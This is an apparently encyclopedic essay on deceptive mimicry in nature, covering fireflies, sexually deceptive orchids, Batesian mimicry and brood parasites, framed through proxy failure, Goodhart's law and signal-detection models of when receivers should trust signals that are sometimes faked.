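# Deceptive mimicry and the exploitation of biological signals by outsiders, with its lessons for AI proxies

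## What does it mean for an outsider to exploit a signal?

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes that females of another genus, *Photinus*, use to attract mates. *Photinus* males fly to the light, and the *Photuris* females eat them. Biologists call this deceptive mimicry, in which one organism benefits because a second mistakes it for a third. Flowers, snakes, spiders and birds do it too, and naturalists have studied it since the 1860s, when Henry Walter Bates proposed that a species can benefit from looking like a different one. More recently, it has interested people who study how measurements go wrong in institutions and in AI. Male fireflies, education ministries and AI developers all rely on stand-ins that others can fake, because a male firefly cannot check from a distance that a flash comes from a mate, a ministry cannot observe learning directly, and a developer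 cannot observe directly whether a system does what people want.

A *signal* is a trait or act that evolved because it changes the behaviour of whoever perceives it, such as the flash of a female *Photinus*. A push also makes another animal move, but it is not a signal, and *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* uses that contrast to explain why evolutionary biologists need a technical definition. A *cue* is a feature that others use as information although it did not evolve to inform them. Fish bile, for example, did not evolve to inform water fleas, but *Kairomone-like activity of bile and bile components* describes how they detect chemicals from it, gauge the danger and change their behaviour or even their life cycle.

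The *receiver* is the animal or system that perceives a signal and acts on it. An *honest sender* is one whose signal means what the receiver takes it to mean. In mimicry, the honest sender is usually also the *model*, the species or individual that the *mimic* imitates. The mimic is an organism that benefits because receivers mistake it for the model. *Exploiter* is the broadest term, covering any outsider that benefits from a receiver's response to a signal, whether by copying the signal or by listening in on it.

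Many biologists use a narrower definition of a signal, from John Maynard Smith and David Harper, which also requires that the receiver's response evolved. *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals* applies it to flowers. Colour and scent qualify, and both plant and pollinator normally gain from them, except when a deceptive flower offers no reward. The extra requirement makes mimics hard to classify. Orchids of the genus *Ophrys* resemble female bees, and males that try to mate with the flowers spread their pollen. The males' response did evolve, but because of female bees rather than orchids. For such reasons Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, hold that mimicry need not involve signals. On the broader definition the orchid's scent is a signal, since it evolved because of its effect on bees, but the deception works the same way under either definition.

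A mimic can exploit a signal without intending anything. Artiga and Paternotte define deception by function, which is roughly the effect that explains why a trait exists. A trait deceives if its function is to partly copy a model and thereby put the receiver into the state the model would have produced, but with false content. Bolas spiders attract moths by imitating female moth pheromone, and they don't need to know what moths believe to do so. The copy need not be good either. The spider-tailed viper's tail looks only broadly like a spider, but that is enough to lure birds. Resemblance without falsehood does not count as deception by this definition. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a bird that confuses them still avoids a bad meal.

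### Regulators, agents and proxies

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general vocabulary, with which it tries to describe one kind of failure across neuroscience, economics and ecology. A *regulator* is anything with an apparent goal that pursues it by rewarding or selecting others. The *goal* is the state the regulator seeks to bring about, and the *agents* are whatever it rewards or selects. The *proxy* is an output or property of each agent that the regulator uses in place of the goal, because it cannot observe the goal directly.

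John and colleagues open with the example of Hanoi in 1902. French officials feared plague and paid for dead rats, and later for rat tails, at one cent each. Soon people noticed rats without tails running through the city, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the bounty. The colonial government was the regulator, a smaller rat population was the goal, the people who delivered tails were the agents, and the tails were the proxy. John and colleagues call the result *proxy failure*, meaning that the proxy and the goal drift apart, though not necessarily completely. Economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for hitting it.

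On this account, pressure towards failure arises when the regulator's response to the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise the proxy that do not serve the goal. Rat catchers found such ways by thinking, but peacocks can do so without thought. Peahens are the regulator, healthy offspring are the goal, and the tail is the proxy. Males with more impressive tails leave more descendants, whatever their other traits.

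The same terms fit four well-studied kinds of mimicry. The first is sexual deception by orchids. The second is *aggressive mimicry*, in which a predator or parasite lures or deceives its victim by resembling something harmless or attractive, as the *Photuris* fireflies do. The third is *Batesian mimicry*, in which a harmless species gains protection by resembling a harmful one, as non-venomous snakes do when they have the coloured rings of coral snakes. The fourth is mimicry by *brood parasites*, such as cuckoos, which leave their young for another species, the *host*, to raise. The table adds one column to the original scheme.

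| System | Regulator (the receiver) | Goal | Proxy | Agent (the honest sender) | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually deceptive orchids | Male bee or wasp | Mating with a female of his species | Her scent and appearance | Female insect | Orchid |
| Predatory fireflies | Male *Photinus* | Mating with a female of his species | Her flash pattern | Female *Photinus* | Female *Photuris* |
| Batesian mimicry | Predator | Avoiding dangerous or poisonous prey | Warning colours | Prey that really is harmful | Harmless species with similar colours |
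| Brood parasitism | Host parents | Raising their own young | Begging, and earlier the look of the egg | Host's own chick | Parasite's egg or chick |

"Agent" is a slightly odd word for a female firefly, because she is choosing among males while they search for her. But John and colleagues allow a regulator in one relationship to be an agent in another. The warning-colour row is unusual in a different way, because predator and harmful prey both do better if the predator keeps away. The honest sender therefore has nothing to gain by gaming the proxy, and all the trouble comes from the outsider in the last column.

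### Inside cheats and outside exploiters

Much of the cheating that John and colleagues describe in nature comes from the agents themselves. Females of many fish and birds prefer redder males, and biologists often take carotenoids, the pigments responsible, as a sign of good condition. Some male fish produce a different pigment instead, which may take fewer resources to make. Some male birds have feather structures that make them look more colourful without more pigment. In early pregnancy, the mother's body responded to luteinizing hormone as a proxy for the embryo's viability, and embryos cheated by evolving a hormone that mimics it, chorionic gonadotropin.

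A suitor or embryo of this sort is an inside cheat, one that exaggerates its quality within a relationship that exists anyway. The suitor is a real male of the right species, and the embryo is the mother's own. A female who chooses badly loses the difference between the mate she got and the mate she could have had. A male bee that visits an orchid, by contrast, gets no offspring from the visit, because the orchid is not a female bee of any quality, and no honest version of its scent would be useful to him.

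Selection also restrains insiders in a way that it does not restrain outsiders. Some marsupials, for example, bear more young than they have teats; one observer counted 18 newborn Virginia opossums competing for 13 teats. The newborns race to the pouch, and John and colleagues treat speed as the mother's proxy for quality and the newborns' very strong forearms as a way of gaming it. In a commentary published with their article, the ecologist Peter Nonacs objected that a newborn gains nothing by winning a teat if it dies before it breeds. A female that wins may also become a mother whose own newborns race for her teats. He therefore expects selection to settle on a reasonable balance between strong arms and a sound body.

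*Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, the reply by Braganza, John and colleagues (2024), does not accept this. It points out that a newborn has to win the race before anything else can matter, and that a species can sustain a wasteful contest for a long time if selection on the species as a whole is weak. The reply may be right about opossums. But whether or not Nonacs's restraint works within a species, it does not apply to an outsider, since an orchid never becomes a male bee and a cuckoo chick never grows up to feed a brood of its own. The losses fall on another species' descendants, and the exploiter suffers only indirectly, if receivers become scarce or stop responding.

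An outsider can also harm the honest sender. According to *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, mimics of a warning signal suffer fewer attacks, while the defended species suffers more of them.

### Proxy exploitation

The original article did not separate insiders from outsiders. It mentions weeds that have evolved to resemble crops, which are outsiders, in the same paragraph as selfish genes. Watve (2024) introduced the separate category in *Proxy failure in academia*. He complained that John and colleagues had hardly covered academia, where he thinks proxy failure has gone further than anywhere else. He used the term *proxy exploitation* for cases in which a party outside a field profits from the proxies that the field uses.

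Watve's example is journal publishing. Universities and funders judge researchers partly by the prestige of the journals that print their papers. Watve argues that profit-making publishers depend almost entirely on that prestige. The more prestigious journals often charge authors more and earn more, while contributing little to the science. Braganza and colleagues put the profit margins of private academic publishers at 20 to 40%. *Proxy failures in practice* (Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues, 2024) also cites publishing, as one of several cases in which a proxy serves its users badly even though no feedback loop is driving it further from the goal.

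A publisher is an awkward example of an outsider, though, because it owns the journals whose prestige serves as the proxy. It also charges for a real signal, publication in a famous journal, instead of faking one as an orchid does. Watve distinguishes this case from what he calls proxy complementarity, in which two insiders, authors and journals, cheat together by inflating citation counts because both gain. Outsiders who actively distort a proxy are closer to the mimics. AI researchers discuss them as a cause of adversarial Goodhart, the failure of a proxy because other agents manipulate it for their own ends.

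Nonacs gave the better example of an outsider in his commentary, although he did not use Watve's term. He proposed warning colours as a more convincing case of proxy failure than the opossums. *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual sequence, in which the signal benefits both the poisonous prey and the predator, and a third species then often evolves to copy it. Nonacs stressed that the system rarely collapses, even though many harmless species use the colours and the colours may become a very inaccurate guide to danger. His explanation was that a predator can suffer extreme harm if it treats a true warning as a fake.

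Braganza and colleagues connected the two commentaries, writing that copied warning colours fit the label of proxy exploitation well. Biologists had been describing this kind of exploitation since Bates, although Watve had suspected that his new categories would be hard to find outside academia.

The reply also limits the term to systems that are not nested, meaning that neither is part of the other. John and colleagues had already named the nested case *proxy appropriation*, in which a larger system makes use of a failed proxy in one of its parts. Their example is artificial sweetener. Sweetness is the tongue's proxy for energy-rich food, and aspartame triggers it without the calories, which is what the person wants. A predator and a harmless snake are not nested, because the snake is not part of the predator and the two do not belong to a larger organism whose purposes the deception serves.

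### Open failure, closed failure and the treadmill

Watve's and Kapeller's cases did not meet the original definition of proxy failure, which required the pursuit of the proxy to be what spoils it, so Braganza and colleagues widened the definition. In *closed* proxy failure, the optimization that uses the proxy makes the proxy worse, as when the Hanoi bounty caused people to breed rats. In *open* proxy failure, the proxy fails for reasons outside that optimization, as when a psychological test was always a poor measure of its trait. Braganza and colleagues admit that the classification can depend on where one draws the boundary. If competition for journal space favours simple scores over hard questions about what the scores measure, the poor test becomes a closed failure.

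Open and closed failures need different remedies, which can be opposite. Relying more heavily on the proxy may still help with an open failure, but it tends to make a closed one worse. The reply classifies proxy exploitation as an open failure, which is debatable for mimics because the receivers' own choices determine which copies succeed.

Receivers can also change what they respond to. John and colleagues use the term *proxy treadmill*, from earlier work by McCoy and David Haig, for repeated rounds in which agents game a proxy and the receiver changes it or adds another. It has three hallmarks. *Instability* means that the contest never settles permanently, because each correction opens new ways to cheat. *Escalation* means more of the same proxy. For example, embryos now produce enormous amounts of chorionic gonadotropin, and mothers require those amounts. *Elaboration* means a change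 in kind, through modified or additional proxies. Mutations have made the embryo's hormone stay in the mother's circulation for longer, and selectors in education now consider extracurricular activities as well as test scores. John and colleagues reserve the term for contests over a signal and how the receiver interprets it, so an arms race in which a predator and its prey merely keep getting faster is not a proxy treadmill.

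## When does it pay to trust a signal that is sometimes faked?

A receiver that meets fakes can keep using a signal but demand a more convincing version before it acts. It often does best to accept some fakes. Signal detection theory, which began as a way to separate information from noise in communication systems, shows how convincing the signal should be. *Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory* (Smyth, Pearce and Oaten, 1975) was among the first papers to apply the theory to mimics.

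### The receiver's best rule

Suppose the receiver perceives a single number, x, such as the strength of a scent. Honest senders mostly produce high values and fakes mostly produce low ones, but the ranges overlap, so x alone cannot settle who sent the signal. The receiver can accept the signal, which means acting as if the sender were honest, or refuse it. Its best choice depends on these quantities:

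- p is the fraction of senders that are honest, so 1 − p is the fraction that are fakes.
- b is the benefit of accepting an honest sender, compared with refusing it.
- c is the cost of accepting a fake, compared with refusing it.
- f_honest(x) is the relative frequency with which honest senders produce a signal of strength x.
- f_fake(x) is the same frequency for fakes.

Among all the signals of strength x that the receiver meets, honest ones occur in proportion to p × f_honest(x) and fakes in proportion to (1 − p) × f_fake(x). Each honest one is worth b and each fake costs c, so accepting pays when p × b × f_honest(x) is greater than (1 − p) × c × f_fake(x). Dividing both sides gives the usual form of the rule, which is to accept when

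f_honest(x) / f_fake(x) > (1 − p)c / (pb)

The left side, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often honest senders produce this signal than fakes do. The right side is how large that ratio has to be. It rises when fakes become more common or more harmful, and it falls when honest senders become more valuable. If a higher x always points more strongly to an honest sender, the receiver needs only one cut-off, the *acceptance threshold*, which is how convincing a signal must be before the receiver acts on it. Birds seem to behave roughly this way. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, they were more cautious towards imitation insects that looked more like wasps, although all the imitations carried the same reward.

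### Why honest senders pay for extra fakes

Suppose signals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for fakes and 2 for honest senders. Accepting an honest sender gains b = 1, and accepting a fake loses c = 4. The likelihood ratio of honest to fake for a signal x is then e^(2x − 2), so the threshold for acceptance is 1 + ½ ln[(1 − p)c/(pb)], where p is the proportion of honest senders.

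| Fakes among senders | Threshold | Honest senders refused | Fakes accepted | Average payoff per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 8% | 28% | 0.72 |
| 30% | 1.27 | 23% | 10% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.79 | 79% | 0.3% | 0.01 |

Honest senders and fakes are equally likely to produce a signal of exactly 1, so the receiver can judge it only by the frequency of fakes and the stakes. If 10% of senders are fakes, the receiver should accept the signal, because the expected gain (0.9 × 1) is more than the expected loss (0.1 × 4). If 30% are fakes, it should refuse the same signal, because the expected gain (0.7 × 1) is less than the expected loss (0.3 × 4).

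Much of the harm from this extra caution falls on honest senders. In 1,000 encounters with 10% fakes, the receiver accepts about 28 fakes and refuses about 72 honest senders. With 30% fakes, it accepts about 31 fakes but refuses about 163 honest senders, even though it meets 200 fewer of them. Each fake's chance of success also drops, from 28% to 10%. Biologists call it *negative frequency dependence* when a type does worse as it becomes more common.

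The receiver also loses, but less than if it had kept its old threshold. At 30% fakes, the old threshold of 0.59 would earn it 0.31 per encounter instead of 0.41.

As long as the two curves stay the same, the receiver cannot reduce both kinds of error at once, because a stricter threshold refuses more honest senders and a looser one accepts more fakes. To reduce both, it needs curves that overlap less. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bird whose curves seem to do so. The cuckoo finch lays its eggs in the nests of several warbler species in southern Zambia. Dixit and colleagues imitated this by replacing one egg in each nest with an egg from another female of the same species.

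The zitting cisticola, one of the hosts, lays eggs of six distinct types, and each female lays only one type. In 90 trials, cisticolas accepted 40% of the foreign eggs and only once rejected an egg of their own. The other three hosts accepted about half of the foreign eggs and rejected their own more often. Cisticolas are probably better at rejecting foreign eggs than these trials suggest, because the replacement egg matched the host's type more often than it would by chance. Dixit and colleagues estimate that cisticolas accept about 15% of real cuckoo finch eggs, compared with 35% for the tawny-flanked prinia, whose eggs vary continuously.

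They present this as an exception to the expected trade-off, but the rule above covers it. If the six types are equally common among the parasite's eggs, an egg of the host's own type has a likelihood ratio of 6, and an egg of any other type has a ratio of zero. Because the types are distinct, each female can tell the parasite's eggs from her own more easily than the prinia can. The comparison covers only four host species, so some other difference between the birds could be responsible.

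### When the copy is perfect

If a mimic copies its model perfectly, the two curves coincide and the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the receiver perceives. The receiver should then accept every signal if pb is greater than (1 − p)c, and refuse every signal otherwise. With the stakes used so far, a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, accepting produces an average loss once more than one sender in five is a fake.

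Warning colours can remain effective despite far more copying. Suppose a predator loses 20 units by attacking a harmful animal and gains 1 by eating a harmless one. Heeding a true warning by keeping away then saves 20, so b is 20, and heeding a false one forgoes a gain of 1, so c is 1. Attacking is worthwhile on average only when fewer than 1 in 21 of the animals with the warning colours are harmful. A predator that cannot tell mimics from models should therefore avoid them all even when mimics outnumber models by almost 20 to 1.

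The same reasoning applies to alarm calls. Unreliable calls can remain common when ignoring a true alarm is dangerous and responding to a false one does little harm, according to *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of capuchin monkeys. So a high rate of fakes does not by itself show that the receiver is making a mistake.

### Paying to check

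A predator that cannot distinguish harmful prey from harmless mimics by sight may be able to do so by taste. Suppose tasting an animal always gives the right answer but reduces the predator's payoff by k. If the predator tastes every animal and eats only the harmless ones, its average payoff per encounter is (1 − p) − k. That is better than avoiding them all when k is less than 1 − p, and better than attacking them all when k is less than 20p.

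With k at 0.5, checking is the best policy whenever between 1 in 40 and 1 in 2 of the animals are harmful. If 1 in 10 is harmful, a predator that can only look will leave the mimics alone, but one that can check by tasting will eat them all. A check is worth most near the break-even point of 1 in 21, where a predator that couldn't check would do equally well by attacking or staying away. Even there it is worth no more than about 0.95, so checking is never the best policy when k is higher than that.

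If wrongly trusting a signal and wrongly ignoring it did equal harm, the break-even point would come when half the signals were fake, and checking would be most valuable there. The experiment in *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* fits this fairly well. Researchers put out 4,800 mealworms in parks in Nanning and Kyoto, injecting some with bitter quinine and giving harmless mimics the same coloured background. Wild birds most often tasted and then abandoned the prey when mimics made up 40% or 60% of the mixture.

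This is indirect evidence about checking, because the researchers counted only partly eaten prey. A bird that tasted a mimic and then finished it left no sign of having checked. Rejections as a share of all attacks peaked at middling frequencies only in Kyoto. In Nanning they were highest when every worm was bitter, as expected if birds simply drop whatever tastes bad. The birds also tended to puncture a worm or pull off its head before abandoning it, so a check can kill an honest sender.

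### Acceptance thresholds in animals

In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve worked out how an animal's threshold for accepting others should shift when it decides whom to admit, feed or mate with. The best threshold depends on how often the animal meets desirable and undesirable individuals and on how much harm each kind of error does. His models separate guards, which must judge whoever arrives, from searchers, which can turn one candidate down and look for another.

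*The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) reviews 361 papers that cited Reeve's work. In one of its examples, honeybees admit both nest-mates and strangers more readily when nectar is plentiful, because robbery by other colonies then does less harm. In the notation above, c falls, so the threshold falls too.

An individual's threshold can also change with experience. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* describes grey bushchats, most of which tolerated a blue model egg that poorly matched their own. When the researchers first simulated parasitism with an obviously different kind of egg, most of the birds then rejected the blue egg.

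Only 45 of the 361 papers drew a hypothesis directly from Reeve's models. About 80% of those found what the models predicted, 9% found something else, and the rest had mixed results. That is decent support, but it comes from a count of papers rather than a formal meta-analysis, and Reeve was one of the reviewers. More than three quarters of these tests concerned just one of his six models, which describes a guard whose payoffs do not depend on how common each type is. None tested his model of an animal that searches repeatedly, such as a male looking for one mate after another, although that model is the closest to the situation of a male bee among orchids or a male firefly among predators.

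### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that the receiver knows how common fakes are, that the gains and losses stay the same, and that the receiver bears its own losses.

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* notes that real receivers have to estimate how common fakes are, though not necessarily consciously. These estimates go out of date, as with the receiver above that kept its old threshold and earned 0.31. They can also be hard to correct. A predator that leaves an animal alone never learns whether the warning was true, so overcaution may last longer than recklessness.

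Inexperience has a similar effect to a good disguise. Lynn (2005), in *Learning to avoid aposematic prey*, used overlapping curves to represent a young predator's uncertainty about what to do, even when it can easily tell two kinds of prey apart. Older theories of learning implied that a predator needs a fixed number of bad meals to learn to avoid harmful prey, or fewer when such prey are common. In three experiments, however, birds attacked a greater number of warningly coloured prey when those prey were common.

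In Lynn's model, a moving threshold explains this. If harmful prey rise from a quarter of the total to three quarters, with equal stakes and curves two standard deviations apart, the chance that the predator attacks a given harmful animal it meets falls from about 33% to 6%. But the total number of such attacks rises at first, because there are more harmful animals, and then falls.

Whether a predator should trust a warning signal depends partly on what other food is available. *Calculated risk-taking by predators as a factor in Batesian mimicry* (Dill, 1975) simulates predators that take fewer risks when other prey is plentiful. If a good alternative meal cuts the gain from eating a harmless animal from 1 to 0.1, the break-even point in the warning-colour example moves from 1 in 21 to 1 in 201. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* (Honma, Takakura and Nishida,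 2008) simulates predators that learn, forget and compare perfect mimics with other food. When other food was abundant, additional mimics did not increase the danger to the species they copied. Extra fakes may therefore not harm honest senders when receivers can easily do without the whole group.

The receiver's own condition matters too, because a starving animal can't be choosy. Standard models treat each payoff as a change in lifetime fitness, as *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* explains, so they reduce all later decisions to one fixed number. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) showed that this can get the direction of the effect wrong. It modelled a prey animal that uses one unit of energy per time step, gains two by feeding, and dies if it runs out of energy or feeds while a predator is near. The animal must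 build up ten units before it can breed.

When predators are more common, this model implies that such an animal should demand stronger evidence of danger before it flees, whereas the standard rule implies that it should flee more readily. Fleeing only postpones its meal, and it will then be hungrier and face the same risk again. The standard result returns if fleeing uses no energy, and an animal should also wait if the danger is likely to pass soon.

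Holen and Sherratt (2020) reviewed a wider range of models with repeated encounters, including models of prey choice, mate search and aggressive mimicry. In these models, a higher chance of a bad outcome can make the receiver either more or less accepting. It becomes more accepting only where the outcome is worse than the alternatives but not harmful in itself. If the model species is a poor meal rather than a poisonous one, some classic predictions about Batesian mimicry can reverse, because a predator surrounded by poor meals has less to lose by trying one. The simple rule is safest where a mistake does real harm and the receiver's other prospects do not depend much on how common the fakes are.

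Animals mostly bear their own losses, since a bird that makes bad choices leaves fewer descendants, but a clerk who pays bounties out of public money may not. Suppose each fake causes a loss of 4, of which he bears only 1. With 10% fakes and the curves used above, the threshold that is best for him lets in 54% of the fakes instead of 28%, and the average payoff to everyone together drops from 0.72 to 0.67. If he loses nothing from fakes, he does best to accept every claim, and if he is blamed for fakes but gets no credit for honest claims, he does best to refuse them all.

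Even a receiver that bears all its losses may have little control over how often it is right, because the difficulty of telling honest senders from mimics can evolve. *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure* (Sheehan and Reeve, 2020) models a contest in which the receiver, the honest sender and the mimic all put effort into influencing recognition. At the stable outcome, the chance of a correct choice equals the honest sender's stake divided by the combined stakes of the honest sender and the mimic. If the mimic has three times as much at stake as the honest sender, the receiver chooses correctly only a quarter of the time.

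The receiver's own stake drops out of the formula because the honest sender cuts its effort by exactly as much as the receiver adds. This exact cancellation requires all three parties to make some effort and the receiver's costs to rise with the square of its effort. When Sheehan and Reeve made those costs rise linearly instead, the receiver either made no effort or increased it without limit.

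## How do orchids use male insects' search for mates?

Male insects that try to mate with sexually deceptive orchids carry pollen from one flower to the next, usually without getting any nectar. At least 22 orchid genera include sexually deceptive species, according to *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)*. Biologists have also found a daisy and an iris that attract pollinators this way.

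Most of the victims are solitary bees and wasps, whose males benefit from reaching females quickly. Female thynnine wasps, for example, spend most of their lives underground. *Pyrazines Attract Catocheilus Thynnine Wasps* describes how a female ready to mate perches on low vegetation and releases a scent. Patrolling males find her quickly, and the successful one carries her to a source of nectar. A male that stopped to inspect every female closely would often lose her to a rival, and the orchids depend on males skipping that inspection.

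### From scent to pollen

Orchids attract male insects in search of mates mostly by scent. Paulus (2019), in *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination*, describes how this works in *Ophrys*, a mainly Mediterranean genus. The flower's scent draws the male from a distance and, once he is close, triggers his attempt to mate. At close range he can also see the flower, which in *Ophrys speculum* has a shiny blue patch that resembles a female wasp's wings and reddish hairs like those on her body. But males generally ignore the sight of an *Ophrys* flower if they cannot smell it.

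Once the male lands on the lip, the large modified petal that most resembles a female, he positions himself by touch. He can feel which way a female is facing from the direction of her body hairs, and the hairs on the lip guide him in the same way. As he tries to mate, he touches bundles of pollen called pollinia, which stick to his head in some *Ophrys* species and to the tip of his abdomen in others.

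A fresh pollen bundle cannot pollinate anything for the first two or three minutes, until its stalk dries and bends forward, bringing the pollen into position for the next flower. The orchid therefore needs the same male to be fooled twice, but it needs few such males because one well-pollinated *O. speculum* flower produces about 120,000 seeds.

The height of the flower also matters. Paulus and a colleague offered *O. speculum* flowers at 5, 10 and 15 centimetres to male wasps that search for females just above the ground. The lowest flowers attracted the most mating attempts, and in wild populations the lowest flowers also set the most fruit.

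Some species use only part of this sequence. Phillips, Bohman and colleagues (2023, *Sexual attraction with pollination during feeding behaviour*) watched wasps at *Caladenia robinsonii*, an Australian orchid whose sexual scent comes from the tips of its sepals. Of the wasps that landed, 57% tried to mate with those tips and 27% tried to feed at the base of the lip, but feeding usually moved the pollen. Orchids can also deceive the same wasp with differently shaped flowers, as do the two described by de Jager, Reiter and colleagues (2025, *Sexually deceptive orchids with distinct flower morphologies elicit different behaviours*).

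### What the scents contain

*Ophrys* flowers release more than 100 volatile compounds, and for a long time chemists could not tell which mattered. Florian Schiestl, Paulus and others solved the problem in 1999 for *Ophrys sphegodes* and its pollinator, the bee *Andrena nigroaenea*. They separated the scents of the flowers and of female bees into their components, and recorded which ones triggered electrical responses in male bees' antennae. According to Paulus, the antennae responded to 16 compounds that the flower and the female both produce. Males in the field then made mating movements when exposed to a mixture of only those 16.

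The active compounds are alkanes and alkenes, which are common hydrocarbons, and their particular blend makes the scent specific. The compounds resemble those in the waxy coating of plants. Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014) suggest in *Sexual deception* that very small chemical changes could have turned this wax into a sexual scent with little extra burden on the plant.

The Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* has a much simpler scent. Schiestl and colleagues showed in 2003 that it attracts its wasp with a single compound. *Evidence for the Involvement of Fatty Acid Biosynthesis and Degradation* identifies the compound as chiloglottone 1 and the wasp as *Neozeleboria cryptoides*. The related orchid *C. valida* attracts a different wasp with the same compound, but the two orchids mostly grow in different places.

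Chemists know less about *Cryptostylis*, the tongue orchids. All five Australian species depend on males of one wasp, *Lissopimpla excelsa*, and almost a century ago the naturalist Edith Coleman showed that these males could find hidden flowers. *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?* (Phillips, van Kints and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the orchid copies a raw material of the female's scent rather than the scent itself.

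Earlier work had found an acid in *Cryptostylis ovata* that brought males close but did not make them try to mate. The most attractive parts of the flower also contained two long-chain alkenes. When the researchers put these on plastic flowers together with the acid, some males tried to mate, but frequent attempts required several milligrams, an unnaturally large dose. Such alkenes can break down in air into aldehydes, which evaporate more easily. So the researchers replaced the alkenes with about 0.003 milligrams of the aldehydes they expected them to form.

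In 12 three-minute trials with the acid and aldehydes, 27 males landed and eight tried to mate. In 19 trials with the acid and alkenes, 14 landed and two tried to mate. Aldehydes without the acid produced one landing and no mating attempts.

Several insects release substances, called *pro-pheromones*, that turn into attractive scents in the air. *C. ovata* would be the first plant known to copy one. The trials showed that the aldehydes work in tiny amounts, but did not establish where they come from. The flowers contained a little of one aldehyde, traces of another and no detectable amount of the third, and the plant may make them itself. Phillips and colleagues suggest treating flowers with antioxidants, which should weaken the scent if it depends on breakdown in air.

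Male insects can find an orchid's scent at least as attractive as that of their own females. Ayasse, Schiestl and colleagues (2003), in *Pollinator attraction in a sexually deceptive orchid by means of unconventional chemicals*, found that males preferred the flowers of *Ophrys speculum* to their own females. Paulus, who took part in that work, later wrote that choice tests with unmated females had shown no essential difference. Either result contradicts chemists' earlier assumption that *Ophrys* scents were inferior copies, which males would ignore once real females were present. In 2008, Nicolas Vereecken and Schiestl reported that male bees reacted more strongly to another orchid's scent than to the slightly different scent of local females. Selection on an orchid favours whatever scent males respond to most, even if no local female smells quite like it.

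### What males and females lose

In 2008, *Orchid sexual deceit provokes ejaculation*, by Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein, showed that male wasps visiting tongue orchids frequently ejaculate and waste large amounts of sperm. Biologists had long considered the harm to the insects negligible. About three quarters of the wasps left sperm on the flowers, although most stopped mating with them after repeated visits. Later work found that the males can run out of sperm, at least for a time.

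This is an extreme case. Researchers have confirmed ejaculation in only one other sexually deceptive plant, a South African orchid that beetles pollinate, although they may have missed it elsewhere because sperm is hard to detect on flowers. In other species, the harm to the insect ranges from a few seconds of wasted time to death in flowers that trap their visitors. Lehtonen and Whitehead also mention males that break off mating with a female to inspect a flower.

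The orchids' deception can also harm female wasps. *How an orchid harms its pollinator* (2002), by Bob Wong and Schiestl, compared female wasps on their own with females placed near orchids. The females near orchids attracted fewer males, and none of those males tried to mate with them. Females in large patches of orchids also attracted fewer males than females in small patches. The females are honest senders, and they lose mates because the orchids use the same signal.

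Female insects may be able to limit the damage orchids do to them. Wong, Salzmann and Schiestl found in *Pollinator attractiveness increases with distance from flowering orchids* that females attracted more males when they were further from the flowers. A female could therefore gain by walking away from the orchids before she releases her scent. But she might also move because the orchids' scent makes the place seem full of other females, with whom her young would compete for food.

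None of these studies measured how many offspring a male or female loses over a lifetime because of the orchids, so nobody can say how strongly the orchids select for warier insects. A missed mating may matter little if the male finds another female the next day, but a great deal if he never finds one.

### Learning to avoid a flower

Males learn from their mistakes, at least briefly. In trials with a small patch of *C. ovata*, an average of 33% of the wasps that landed tried to mate with the first flower they visited. About three quarters of the visitors then left the patch at once. Males tried to mate on 22% of visits to a second flower and 11% of the rarer visits to a third. Field researchers have to keep moving their flowers because males soon avoid the old locations.

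A male parasitic wasp usually stays away from a spot where he has mated with a real female, even if researchers put a new unmated female there. He would do this without orchids too, so his avoidance of places with orchids need not be a defence against them. This avoidance may also help explain why females near orchids do badly, since males that avoid the place also avoid the females there.

Some males learn to recognize individual flowers. In a series of experiments, Paulus and his colleagues placed a potted *Ophrys* among 10 to 12 male long-horned bees. Nearly all the males tried to mate with its flowers, but within 15 to 30 minutes they stopped landing. Moving the plant did not revive their interest, so they had not simply learned to avoid a particular place. A new plant of the same species did, but only two or three times before the males gave up entirely.

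Males that had never encountered the old plant responded to it at full strength, so its flowers had not lost their scent. The males that had stopped landing might instead have marked the flowers with a scent of their own. To test this, the researchers cut flowers in half lengthwise and presented one half of each. When landings stopped, they swapped in the untouched halves, which could carry no marks. The males still ignored them but immediately visited halves from a different plant.

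The males seem to learn both scent and appearance. In *O. sphegodes*, the proportions of the scent compounds differ between plants and even between flowers on one stem, and male bees avoid the particular scent that deceived them. Insects can make such fine distinctions. Wright, Kottcamp and Thomson trained honeybees with two mixtures of the same two odours in *Generalization Mediates Sensitivity to Complex Odor Features in the Honeybee* (2008). When one mixture brought sugar and the other salt, the bees could tell apart proportions about twice as close together as when both brought sugar.

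*Ophrys heldreichii*, which grows on Crete, has bright, intricate patterns on its lip. In *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid* (2015), Stejskal, Streinzer and colleagues analysed 161 of these patterns and found that they were more similar within a plant than between plants. They also filmed ten male bees. The males flew in too fast to study the pattern and tried to mate for a median of 5.7 seconds. Afterwards they hovered a few centimetres away, facing the flower, for a median of 25.4 seconds.

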